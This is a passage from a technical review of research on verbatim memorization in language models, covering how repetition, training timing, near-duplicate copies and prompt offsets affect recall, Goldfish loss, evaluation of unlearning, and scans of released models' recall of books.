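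The original training data gives a rough idea of how many repetitions a long match requires. Of the sampled sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized, 94% appeared at least once per 5 million training examples. That rate amounts to about 29 appearances over a full run of 300 billion tokens, in examples of 2,048 tokens. Huang and colleagues checked the other 6% by hand. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and another fifth had variants with different spacing, punctuation or wording that an exact search had missed. The rest were mostly number sequences, repeated phrases and combinations of common patterns, and none of the 6% was a convincing case of memorization from one exposure.

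No fixed number of repetitions was enough for every model. After 20 exposures, the 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced longer stretches than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Huang and colleagues also injected the same text after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of ordinary training, and the later checkpoints memorized more of it from the same number of exposures.

Their explanation is that a better language model already predicts much of a new passage, so it has less left to store. To test this, they shuffled the tokens of each sequence, which removes the grammar and meaning but keeps the vocabulary. The models generally memorized less of the shuffled text, which is consistent with this explanation. But later checkpoints memorized the shuffled text better than earlier ones did, so they may also have become better at storing arbitrary strings.

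### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

Huang and colleagues injected text during short periods of extra training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted text throughout full training runs in *Hubble*. They trained 1B and 8B models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each standard model had a counterpart whose data also contained book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions.

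The team randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so frequent passages should have been no inherently easier to learn than rare ones. The team also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted text. The inserted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

One measurement compares a model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on passages that were and were not in its training data. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen training passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table below gives scores for passages from little-read Gutenberg books. The middle columns are for 1B and 8B models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the last column is for an 8B model that was not trained on any of the passages.

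| Copies | 1B | 8B | 8B, passages absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

A single copy had no clear effect, since the 8B model scored 0.539, hardly above the 0.522 of the model that was not trained on the passages. The 1B model needed 64 copies to reach the score that the 8B model reached with 16.

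As in the planted books, verbatim recall required more copies than a detectable change in loss. For the Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant difference in loss after 4 copies. Wei and colleagues also gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 100 exactly. That test showed a difference only from 16 copies.

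With the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens did worse than the one trained on 100 billion in nearly all the memorization tests. On average, 256 copies means one every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and one every 2 billion in the larger. An exposure count from a small experiment therefore can't be applied directly to a commercial model trained on many trillions of tokens. Such a model is usually also much larger, which increases recall, whereas a larger corpus reduces it.

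Hubble also helps interpret the displacement experiment, in which Xu and colleagues put different text before each copy of a passage. Hubble's passages were about 1,000 characters long. Each copy was inserted into a randomly chosen gap between two documents, so the preceding text and the position in the training window varied in Hubble too. Yet verbatim recall began to appear after 16 copies, whereas the 8B model in the displacement experiment recited nothing after 256.

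So changing the text before a passage is not enough to prevent recall. The most likely reason for the difference is that a special token separated Hubble's passages from their neighbours, giving every copy the same recognizable start, while nothing marked the start of the displaced passages. But Hubble also used shorter training windows and tested recall over 100 tokens instead of 500, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

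### Early and late in training

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the copies during one half or one quarter of training. When the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread over the whole run.

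That last comparison also involves spacing, because copies confined to one quarter are four times as dense. Comparing one quarter with another avoids this problem, since the text, number of copies and density are the same. Checkpoints from these runs show the forgetting directly, as the models' probability for Wikipedia passages with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked once they had all appeared, and then fell.

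Together with the Pythia results, this suggests that text from late in training is easier to recall because the model has become better at memorizing by then and because less training follows to overwrite it.

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a recency bias in OLMo-2 13B, a released model. Data introduced in the cooldown became significantly more extractable than earlier data, despite fewer total exposures. The cooldown is the final phase of training, in which developers reduce the size of the weight updates towards zero. Developers often also switch to more carefully selected text for this phase, so part of the difference may come from the text itself.

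The opposite pattern is a primacy effect, in which models better recall text seen earlier in training. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss AI Initiative's 8B and 70B models, describes a possible case. The developers placed one set of Gutenberg sequences in the first 9 trillion of the 70B model's 15 trillion training tokens and another set in the next 3 trillion. Among the 5% of sequences with the strongest recall, the earlier set scored higher, in some conditions by 0.1 on ROUGE-L, or about 50 more matching tokens in a 500-token suffix.

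The developers warn that the text in the two sets may differ in complexity. Average recall in both models also stayed at about 0.18, the level of unrelated text, even after 128 exposures, so any effect is limited to a small group of sequences. The most strongly recalled of these came from famous works, which also appear all over the web, and the timing of those web copies is unknown. Training also continued for another 3 trillion tokens after the later set, including the whole cooldown. Apertus therefore doesn't contradict the OLMo-2 result. The evidence for recency is stronger, mainly because Hubble moved the same passages from one part of training to another.

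The low average in Apertus has two plausible causes. One is Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the learning objective. The model doesn't learn to predict those tokens from that passage, so it tends to go wrong when it reaches them. In the planted-book experiments, models trained this way stayed below 0.4 on ROUGE-L even after 128 exposures. The other is dilution, because the copies in Apertus were spread over trillions of tokens. Measuring how much each contributed would require a model of the same scale trained without Goldfish loss.

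### Passages that disappear and return

Forgetting during training isn't always permanent. Duan and colleagues followed passages that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had apparently seen only once, early in training. They chose complex passages, which a compression program could shrink by less than 20%. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model with 32 tokens from a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it generated into the passage's actual text.

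From one checkpoint to the next, the scores improved about as often as they worsened. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had apparently not seen them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

To test whether the earlier checkpoint already held the text, they made 200 copies of it, each with a small amount of random noise added to every weight, and kept the output closest to the true passage. This method recovered latent passages from the step-10,000 checkpoint, with scores similar to those the model reached later in training. It didn't recover passages that had stayed unmemorized or passages the model had not yet seen.

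Sampling was much less effective. Duan and colleagues drew 200 outputs at each of four temperatures from the unaltered model and could not reliably recover the latent passages. But the model's loss was clearly lower on these passages than on the others, so a tester could have used the loss to detect that they were there.

The claim that one exposure was enough is less secure. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but near-copies without such a run can pass this filter. Two of the examples they print are boilerplate: an automatic reply directing Spanish speakers to other Ubuntu chat channels, and a blog's disclaimer about product claims. The model's outputs for the chat reply look like other versions of the same message, so the training data probably contained many of them. The noise experiment is still good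 evidence that the weights held text the model was not producing, however many copies were in the training data.

Latent memories seem to conflict with the Hubble results, where recall of heavily repeated passages faded once the copies stopped. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied passages that Pythia models could recite, separating those with more than five exact copies from those with five or fewer. Two control groups had similar copy counts but contained passages the models could not recite. Each of the four groups had 32 passages.

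They then split each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different parts of the training update. For a passage x and one part of the update u, the contribution is

change in loss = −‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ(x), u)

Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the update. It points in the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. The vector u is what training subtracts from the weights because of one source, such as another training text. The first two factors are the lengths of these vectors, and the cosine measures how well their directions agree. If the cosine is positive, the update lowers the loss on x and strengthens the model's memory of x, and if it is negative, the update weakens that memory.

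In Pythia 1B, the cosine between a passage and its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and about 0.18 for controls. Updates from other training text worked against the frequent passages from step 256 onwards, but on average had almost no effect on the rare ones. On this account, a frequent passage needs repeated exposure because other training keeps damaging the memory, while a rare memorized passage happens to be stored where little else interferes.

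This fits the fading in Hubble, but the method is approximate. Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at saved checkpoints instead of tracing the actual updates, and they left out the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. The rare group is also based on counts of exact copies, so some of its passages may have had many near-copies.

Most of the observed memorization began early. By step 10,000 of about 143,000, Pythia 1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. This is compatible with the finding that later checkpoints memorize new text more easily, because a passage that recurs throughout training can be learned early and then maintained, even if the same model would have learned it faster later.

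Eichin and colleagues also found that 10% to 20% of the passages they took from a published list of memorized text failed the exact-match test when they reran it. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, which they attributed to small numerical differences between computer setups. A few such failures after unlearning could therefore be unrelated to the unlearning.

### Near-copies count as exposures

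All these exposure counts depend on what is treated as a copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute. They generated artificial 100-token passages and continued training four small open models on data that contained each passage once, along with several altered versions of it. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made the passage equally easy to identify as training data.

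Shilov and colleagues found that a version of a passage with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for about 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, a version with a random token inserted between every 20 tokens of the original counted for 0.83. Keeping the meaning while changing the words helped only slightly, so the effect comes mainly from shared tokens. The study mainly measured how detectable a passage was, but it found a similar effect on approximate extraction.

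Near-copies are common in real training data. In SlimPajama, a web corpus from which duplicate documents had already been removed, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed by about 10% of their tokens. Shilov and colleagues estimate that each such near-copy counts as 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy, so together they add the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. This brings the effective exposure to around three times the exact count, not including more than 20,000 looser matches. These values come from short periods of additional training, so the total is only a rough estimate for a full run.

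Near-copies also explain the strongest recall in Apertus. Goldfish loss omits or keeps each token based on the 50 tokens before it. It therefore omits the same tokens from every identical copy, but a different line break changes the selection, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens omitted from another. Of the 10,672 Gutenberg sequences tested, 22 scored 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, and all 22 came from widely reproduced works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible.

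The most strongly recalled Apertus sequences didn't show the usual sharp drop with offset either. *Apertus* attributes this to Goldfish loss, but near-copies may be part of the reason. Web pages quote famous works from many starting points, which would make the offset effect weaker for those works than for the planted books.

Popularity alone seems to matter much less than the number of copies. In Hubble, the 1B model memorized passages from popular and obscure Gutenberg books about equally well, and the 8B model did only slightly better on the popular ones. The team had removed web documents that matched the passages, leaving mostly discussion of the books. In an ordinary corpus, popular books would also have more copies and quotations.

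### Choosing passages to test

If a model could not recite a passage before unlearning, its failure to recite it afterward is little evidence that unlearning worked. When a book appeared only once or twice in training, the model will fail to recite most randomly chosen pages even before unlearning. Testers should therefore measure recall of each passage before and after unlearning and report the change. Passages that appeared many times or late in training give the hardest test because the model recalls them best. Testing passages with a range of exposure counts can also reveal a method that removes weak memories but leaves strong ones.

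Outsiders rarely know how often or when a passage appeared in training. If the training data is public, they can search it for copies, but the search should allow for small changes in wording and formatting, or a well-known passage may look rare. For other models, the probability of the true suffix before unlearning is a more direct guide to memorization than a guess about how often the text appeared.

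If the forget set contains one edition of a poem but the retain set contains dozens of slightly different ones, the retrained reference model may still recite the poem, so an unlearned model that also recites it hasn't necessarily failed. But if the aim is to stop the model from reproducing the poem, the developer needs to include the near-copies in the forget set.

Many unlearning methods involve further training, which can weaken recall through ordinary forgetting, whatever text it uses. A tester can therefore give a copy of the original model the same amount of training on unrelated text, and credit the unlearning method only if recall drops more in the unlearned model than in the copy. The passage may also be latent rather than gone, so the tester could repeat the test after adding small random noise to the weights.

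## Released models tested on books and well-known texts

People who test a released model usually don't know how many copies of a book were in its training data, where the training sequences started, or when in training the model was trained on them. They can still test every part of the book and see where recall is strong.

### Scanning whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that has figured in copyright lawsuits. They picked half of the 200 at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, and Pythia's developers used it too. The study included Microsoft's Phi 4 as a comparison because its developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

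A new test started every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extractable suffix, at the usual 0.1% threshold.

A 50-token suffix is roughly 150 to 200 characters long, so each character falls inside 15 to 20 suffixes, and one success among them is enough to count the character as covered. Coverage therefore measures recall from the best nearby starting point, which may be much better than recall from a typical one.

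| Coverage (%) | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 2.6 | 34.8 | 96.3 | 58.2 | 1.7 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5 | 12.5 | 73.6 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 8.7 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9 | 16.2 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 76.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 49.1 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
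| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *The Goldfinch* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Recall for most of the 200 books was closer to that for *Sandman Slim* than to that for *Harry Potter*. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled the most, had coverage below 2% for most books. It could produce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from all of Books3. A tester who looked only at this average would not know that the model could recite nearly all of one novel.

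Famous books generally had the highest coverage, but *The Goldfinch*, a bestseller that won a Pulitzer Prize, had only about 1%. Coverage also varied between books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B covered 14.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and none of his memoir, *The Beautiful Struggle*.

Larger models recalled more, as they did in the training studies, but models of similar size differed widely. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B both had *Ulysses* in their training data, but coverage was 1.6% for Llama 1 and 76.1% for Llama 3.1. Cooper and colleagues doubt that extra copies fully explain the strong recall of the newer Llama models, and they don't know what does. Qwen 2.5 72B has a lower average loss than Llama 3.1 70B but recalled much less, so better overall prediction alone doesn't explain the strong recall.

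### Openings and quotations

Models often recall some text from the start of a book, mainly because the copyright notice is there. Publishers' addresses, chapter lists and author biographies are also easy to extract, since much the same text appears in thousands of books and on websites. The models recalled little else from books such as David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*.

Apart from this boilerplate, models tend to recall passages that are often quoted elsewhere. The seven largest models recalled the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, about 170,000 and 480,000 characters into the file. Both contain famous lines that many websites reproduce. Phi 4 recalled four short passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a Bible passage and a quotation from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. It had presumably learned them from other sources.

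Llama 3.1 70B recalled the middle of the Coates book best, in the essay "The Case for Reparations". Given only the essay's first sentence, the model reproduced about 68% of the essay, roughly 10,000 words, almost word for word. *The Atlantic* had published the essay in 2014, three years before the book came out. The essay's first sentence is deep inside the book but near the start of a copy taken from the magazine's website. A passage's position in a book can therefore be a poor guide to its position in the training sequences.

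For a few books, recall was strong across nearly the whole text. Llama 3.1 70B recalled *Nineteen Eighty-Four* throughout, except for the foreword and appendix in the Books3 edition. Those parts were in the training data too, so one copy in Books3 was probably not enough for strong recall, and the training data probably included many other copies of the novel itself.

The evidence of other copies is clearer for *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, with up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output as context. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of one. Their software inserted a chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop at the end of a chapter, but gave no other help. The model produced a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book, with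 a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the Books3 text.

One of the differences was a line in the first chapter about returning a motorbike to Sirius. The publisher changed this line in 2004. The Books3 copy has the new version, but the model produced the old one, so it must have learned the line from another copy.

*Harry Potter* is about 106,000 tokens long, so it would fill about 13 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the length used in the planted-book experiments. If every copy had been cut at the same places, the offset effect should have produced strong recall near the 13 sequence openings and weak recall between them. Instead, coverage was almost complete, and the model kept going even though a 3,000-token context would usually have contained no sequence opening. The simplest explanation is that different copies were cut at different places.

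### Longer prefixes

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* when prompted with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A test using the standard 50-token prefixes would have missed most of the text the model could reproduce.

As in the planted-book experiments, a longer prefix both adds context and starts earlier in the training sequence. But if the sequences were 8,192 tokens long and every copy had the same boundaries, only about one in ten 800-token prefixes would include the start of a sequence. That is too few to explain the rise from 12.5% to 80%, so most of the gain probably came from the extra context. If copies of the novel had many different boundaries, sequence starts could explain more of the gain.

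Longer prefixes did not make all of the text extractable. Coverage of *Beloved* was levelling off by 800 tokens, and long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every prefix length. Coverage of a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice, so long prefixes were not producing false positives.

### How much strict matching misses

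All the coverage figures require an exact match with one edition. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues measured how much near-verbatim extraction this leaves out. They counted an output as near-verbatim if it was within five edits (single-token insertions, deletions or replacements) of the true 50-token suffix.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given suffix by one or two token replacements. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage.

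The study therefore uses a form of beam search. At each step, the software extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the last token, it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

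A search along the most probable paths is likely to find an extractable suffix because such a suffix consists mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. A token ranked second or lower has a probability of at most 50%, so ten such tokens would bring the suffix's total probability below 0.1%, too low to count as extractable. An extractable 50-token suffix can therefore contain at most nine of them.

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on sequences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The table shows the percentage of these sequences they could extract from the model.

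| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test found fewer than a quarter of the sequences that the loosest test found. The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff, so the loosest test's extra matches were not simply due to chance.

Counting near-copies, 4,324 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable from Llama 2 70B. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of them, or 37%, and for 1,289 the probability of an exact match was zero. Their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%, so they were not borderline cases. In one, the model added a space after a dash, and it produced that version 77.7% of the time.

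Such small differences matter when comparing a model before and after unlearning. If training moves most of the probability from the exact text to a version with different spacing, the exact-match score will fall sharply even though the model still produces the passage. Measuring near-verbatim probability both times would reveal this.

### How Goldfish loss works

Developers can also try to prevent verbatim recall during training. Goldfish loss, which the Apertus developers used, does this by leaving some tokens out of the loss. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) defines it as follows:

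loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it is dropped. |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses dropped tokens as context for later ones.

The software uses a hash function to select which tokens to drop. The function turns the tokens just before each position into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, and the software drops about one token in k based on that number, so identical copies lose the same tokens. If the selection were random for each copy, every token would eventually be a training target.

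When the trained model generates the passage, it has to predict each dropped token from general patterns in language. Suppose one token in three is dropped, and the model gives a probability of 99.9% to every token it was trained to produce and 95% to every dropped one. Its chance of reproducing 16 tokens is then 75.26%, compared with 98.41% after ordinary training. The gap widens quickly as the passage gets longer.

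The method protects against memorization only during training that uses it. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports experiments that continued training 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia pages while dropping half the tokens. Exact recall of these pages was close to that of control pages left out of the extra training, but it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the dropped tokens when it first trained on Wikipedia.

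### Apertus

The Apertus models are the largest test of Goldfish loss in a full training run. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' average recall of the planted Gutenberg sequences stayed at the level of unrelated text for prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens. With greedy decoding, the 70B model's ROUGE-L score was 0.178 for sequences it had never seen and 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times.

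Greedy decoding also made the model repeat itself, which could have hidden some recall, so the developers tried top-p sampling. This brought the variety of words in its output close to that of real books, but ROUGE-L still reached only 0.180 after 128 exposures.

Dropping tokens probably doesn't fully explain the low recall. Apertus drops about one token in 50, so if the 70B model had learned all the others perfectly, it should typically have recited about 50 tokens before reaching a dropped one. Its longest exact run after 128 exposures averaged only 6 or 7 tokens, compared with about 5 for unseen text. The model seems to have learned these passages only weakly, which supports dilution as a second cause.

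The protection failed for the 22 sequences with strong recall, all from canonical works, because their web copies had slightly different formatting. The planted Gutenberg text has a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so the 50 tokens that determine the hash usually include at least two line breaks. A web page with the same poem may break the lines elsewhere or not at all. One extra line-break token changes the hash, and so can a leading space that makes the tokenizer split a word differently. The software then drops different tokens from the two copies.

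Apertus drops about 2% of tokens, or ten in a 500-token passage. If a second version of the passage has an unrelated selection of dropped tokens, the chance that a given token is dropped from both is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. That leaves an average of 0.2 tokens in the passage that the model never learns to produce. By this rough estimate, two differently formatted versions, each repeated often enough, could remove nearly all the protection.

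Some other high scores were false positives. Tables, recipe lists and contents pages follow a template, so a model can match much of the text by continuing the pattern. They also repeat a few words, which makes a long shared sequence more likely when gaps are allowed, as they are in ROUGE-L. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that ROUGE-L tended to be higher when the true suffix had less varied vocabulary. Suffixes with a type-token ratio of 0.4 or less were mostly templated, repetitive text, and the developers filtered them out. In Books3, Cooper and colleagues also found that lists of page numbers left over from file conversion were often extractable.

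### Whether these results contradict the offset effect

Apertus didn't show the sharp drop in recall as offset increased that Xu and colleagues found in the planted books. When the developers moved the prefix from offset 0 to 2,048 in the 5% of sequences with the strongest recall, the scores fluctuated within a narrow range. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that Goldfish loss breaks the dependence on the opening because the dropped tokens prevent the model from forming a continuous chain from the first tokens to the rest.

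That is possible, but web copies that start at many different places could have the same effect. A prefix 1,000 tokens into the planted sequence might also be the start of a web page that begins with the third stanza of a poem. For such texts, the offset in the planted sequence is a poor guide to the prefix's distance from the nearest opening in the training data.

Another problem is that the developers apparently chose a new top 5% of sequences at each offset, since they report that its members varied. The average of the best scores can then stay level even if every passage becomes harder to recite as the prefix moves away from that passage's best starting point. Following only the top sequences from offset 0 would create the opposite bias, since some would have scored well there by luck. It would be better to choose passages by their number of copies and follow the same ones across all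 offsets.

The rest of the Apertus sequences can't show whether recall falls with offset, because their recall was already at the level of unrelated text and could not fall further. The book scans don't measure the effect of offset either, since nobody outside Meta knows where its training sequences began.

These results are consistent with the offset effect in the conditions where Xu and colleagues found it, with ordinary training loss and copies that all start at the same token. But they suggest that when a text has many copies cut in many places, recall doesn't depend much on any single opening. The *Harry Potter* result supports this more strongly than the Apertus result does, because Llama's recall was high and there was no sign that Goldfish loss was involved.

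### When exposure is unknown

*Sandman Slim* was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, but the model couldn't recite it. Given the first paragraph, it invented a different story about a character with nearly the right name and then looped back to the prompt. Prompts of up to two pages did no better. Someone who didn't know about Books3 might have concluded that Meta had never used the novel. Phi 4 recited parts of a book that its developers say they left out of its training data, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that they had included it.

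Even when a book is known to be in the training data, weak recall of a passage could be due to few copies, copies seen early in training, or a prompt that is too short. Scanning from every tenth character reduces the chance of an unlucky starting point, but it can't separate these other causes. Strong recall is just as hard to interpret, because a much-quoted passage may have both more copies and more places where a copy begins.

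Pythia's developers have published both the training data and the order in which the model saw it, so researchers could use it to separate the effects of position and repetition. They could look up passages with similar numbers of copies, find where each copy started in its training sequence, and compare recall between passages that always started at the same point and passages that didn't.

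## Experiments that change the prompt

A tester can change the prompt without knowing how a passage appeared in training. If a second prompt recovers text that the first did not, the model had stored that text, provided that the second prompt didn't reveal it and the model couldn't have guessed it.

### Reaching the middle of a passage

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, borrow the distinction between sequential and random access from computer storage. Sequential access means reciting a memorized passage in order from the beginning, the way most people recite a poem. Random access means starting anywhere, for example at the third line.

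The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on 440 short Wikipedia paragraphs, each with an identifier such as a title or a number. The training data also included practice questions about 400 of the paragraphs, and they tested the model on the other 40.

When given a paragraph's number, the model reproduced the whole paragraph exactly 95% of the time, so it had clearly stored the text. It did much worse when asked for a single sentence other than the first. The table shows how often it produced the requested sentence exactly.

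| Prompt | First sentence | Second sentence | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the paragraph | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Identifier only | 97.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Identifier only, model recites the paragraph first | 95.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% |

Finding the last sentence requires some counting, so another version of the test put a numbered marker around every sentence. The model still got only 34.5% of the sentences right, and most of those were first sentences. When it recited the paragraph before answering, it got 98.5% right.

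In the recitation test, the prompt didn't contain the answer, because the model generated the paragraph itself. Once the paragraph was in the context window, the model only had to copy a sentence from it, so the evidence of memory is the recited paragraph rather than the final answer.

The model also recalled the middle sentences easily when the prompt contained the text just before them. Given an identifier and one sentence from the paragraph, it produced the next sentence 81% of the time, but the previous one only 18.5% of the time. In the planted books, by contrast, a prefix from inside a sequence often failed to trigger the text that followed it. The identifier may explain the difference. It came just before the paragraph in training, so it could have served as an anchor, which a prefix from deep inside a book lacks. The paragraphs' much shorter length and the model's training on the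 task may also have helped.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the training data by making several copies of each paragraph and moving a different sentence to the front of each copy. In the test with numbered sentences, this raised accuracy from 34.5% to 100%, whereas adding the same number of unaltered copies lowered it from 34.5% to 23.5%. This supports the idea that Llama 3.1 70B could recite *Harry Potter* from almost anywhere because different copies started at different places. Extra copies that all start at the same place may do little to help a model recall the middle of a text.

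Larger models had the same difficulty. Qwen1.5 4B got 22.5% of the numbered sentences right, and 100% when it recited the paragraph first. Llama 2 7B improved from 17.0% to 95.5%. But the researchers had trained all these models to recite, and the identifier specified which paragraph to recite. In a harder test, Llama 2 received only a question, and its recitations often didn't match the right paragraph. Reciting first raised its accuracy from 27.6% to 30.6% on one set of questions and lowered it from 24.6% to 22.4% on another.

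Asking the model directly for a sentence from the middle of a passage is therefore a weak test. A better one is to give the model the opening of the passage and let it continue. That won't work if unlearning has suppressed the opening, so testers should also try prefixes taken from just before the sentence.

### Text placed before the prefix

In their test of retrieved documents, Satvaty and colleagues drew 50,000 passages at random from Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, and tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. The prefixes were 32, 64 or 128 tokens long.

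Each suffix was scored three times: with the prefix alone, with a relevant document before the prefix, and with an irrelevant document before it. From 67,655 Wikipedia, PubMed and Stack Exchange texts, search software chose the closest match to the prefix as the relevant document and the most distant as the irrelevant one. This imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

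The table shows how many suffixes passed the study's threshold of about one success in nine million samples, both with the prefix alone and with the prefix after a relevant document. The last two columns follow from the totals and overlaps in the paper.

| Model | Prefix length (tokens) | Passed alone | Passed with document | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
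| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 387 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 317 | 32 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 592 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 279 | 17 | 11 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 567 | 16 | 12 |

With 32-token prefixes, seven of Falcon's suffixes stopped passing when the document was added and seven others started passing, so the total stayed at 44. Llama's total fell by 18%, but seven new suffixes passed, so the document did not have a general protective effect.

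The balance between losses and gains depended on prefix length. With 128-token prefixes, both Llama and OLMo gained more suffixes than they lost, so these results don't show that retrieved documents generally reduce recall.

Most of the extractable suffixes passed under all three conditions. Satvaty and colleagues call this group the context-robust core, and it grew with prefix length. With 32-token prefixes, about 70% of the suffixes that passed either alone or with a relevant document passed both ways. With 128-token prefixes, over 90% did. A longer prefix identifies the passage more clearly, so the text before it matters less.

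The rest form what the paper calls the context-sensitive boundary. Most of these suffixes had probabilities close to the threshold, so a small change was enough to move them across it. Changing the threshold affected how many suffixes passed but not the general pattern.

Some changes were much larger. Llama gave one suffix, boilerplate from an online business directory, a probability of 5.7% when prompted with the prefix alone. The probability fell below 10^-21 when a retrieved question about statistical plots was placed before the prefix.

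Adding text before a passage could also make recall more likely. Given the first lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama had about one chance in 1.7 billion of producing the poem's next 32 tokens. When those lines followed retrieved text that included a question about a word for someone who loves silence, the chance rose to about one in 6,700. This is still below the usual 0.1% threshold, but it is a very large increase from a document that has little to do with the poem.

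The document's relevance made some difference when prefixes were short. With 32-token prefixes, 61% to 70% of the suffixes that passed under at least one condition had a lower probability after the relevant document than after the irrelevant one. With 128-token prefixes, the split was close to even.

Putting an irrelevant document first resembles the filler test for the offset effect, but it can't show what causes the effect, because the researchers chose documents by topic and didn't try to return each prefix to its position in training.

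A chat format reduced measured recall far more than the documents did. In training, the suffix came directly after the prefix, but the chat format puts a marker between them to open the assistant's turn. A model may fail to continue a passage across that marker even if it would continue the plain text. Testers who have the weights should therefore prompt with the plain text as well.

### Combining prompts, model sizes and checkpoints

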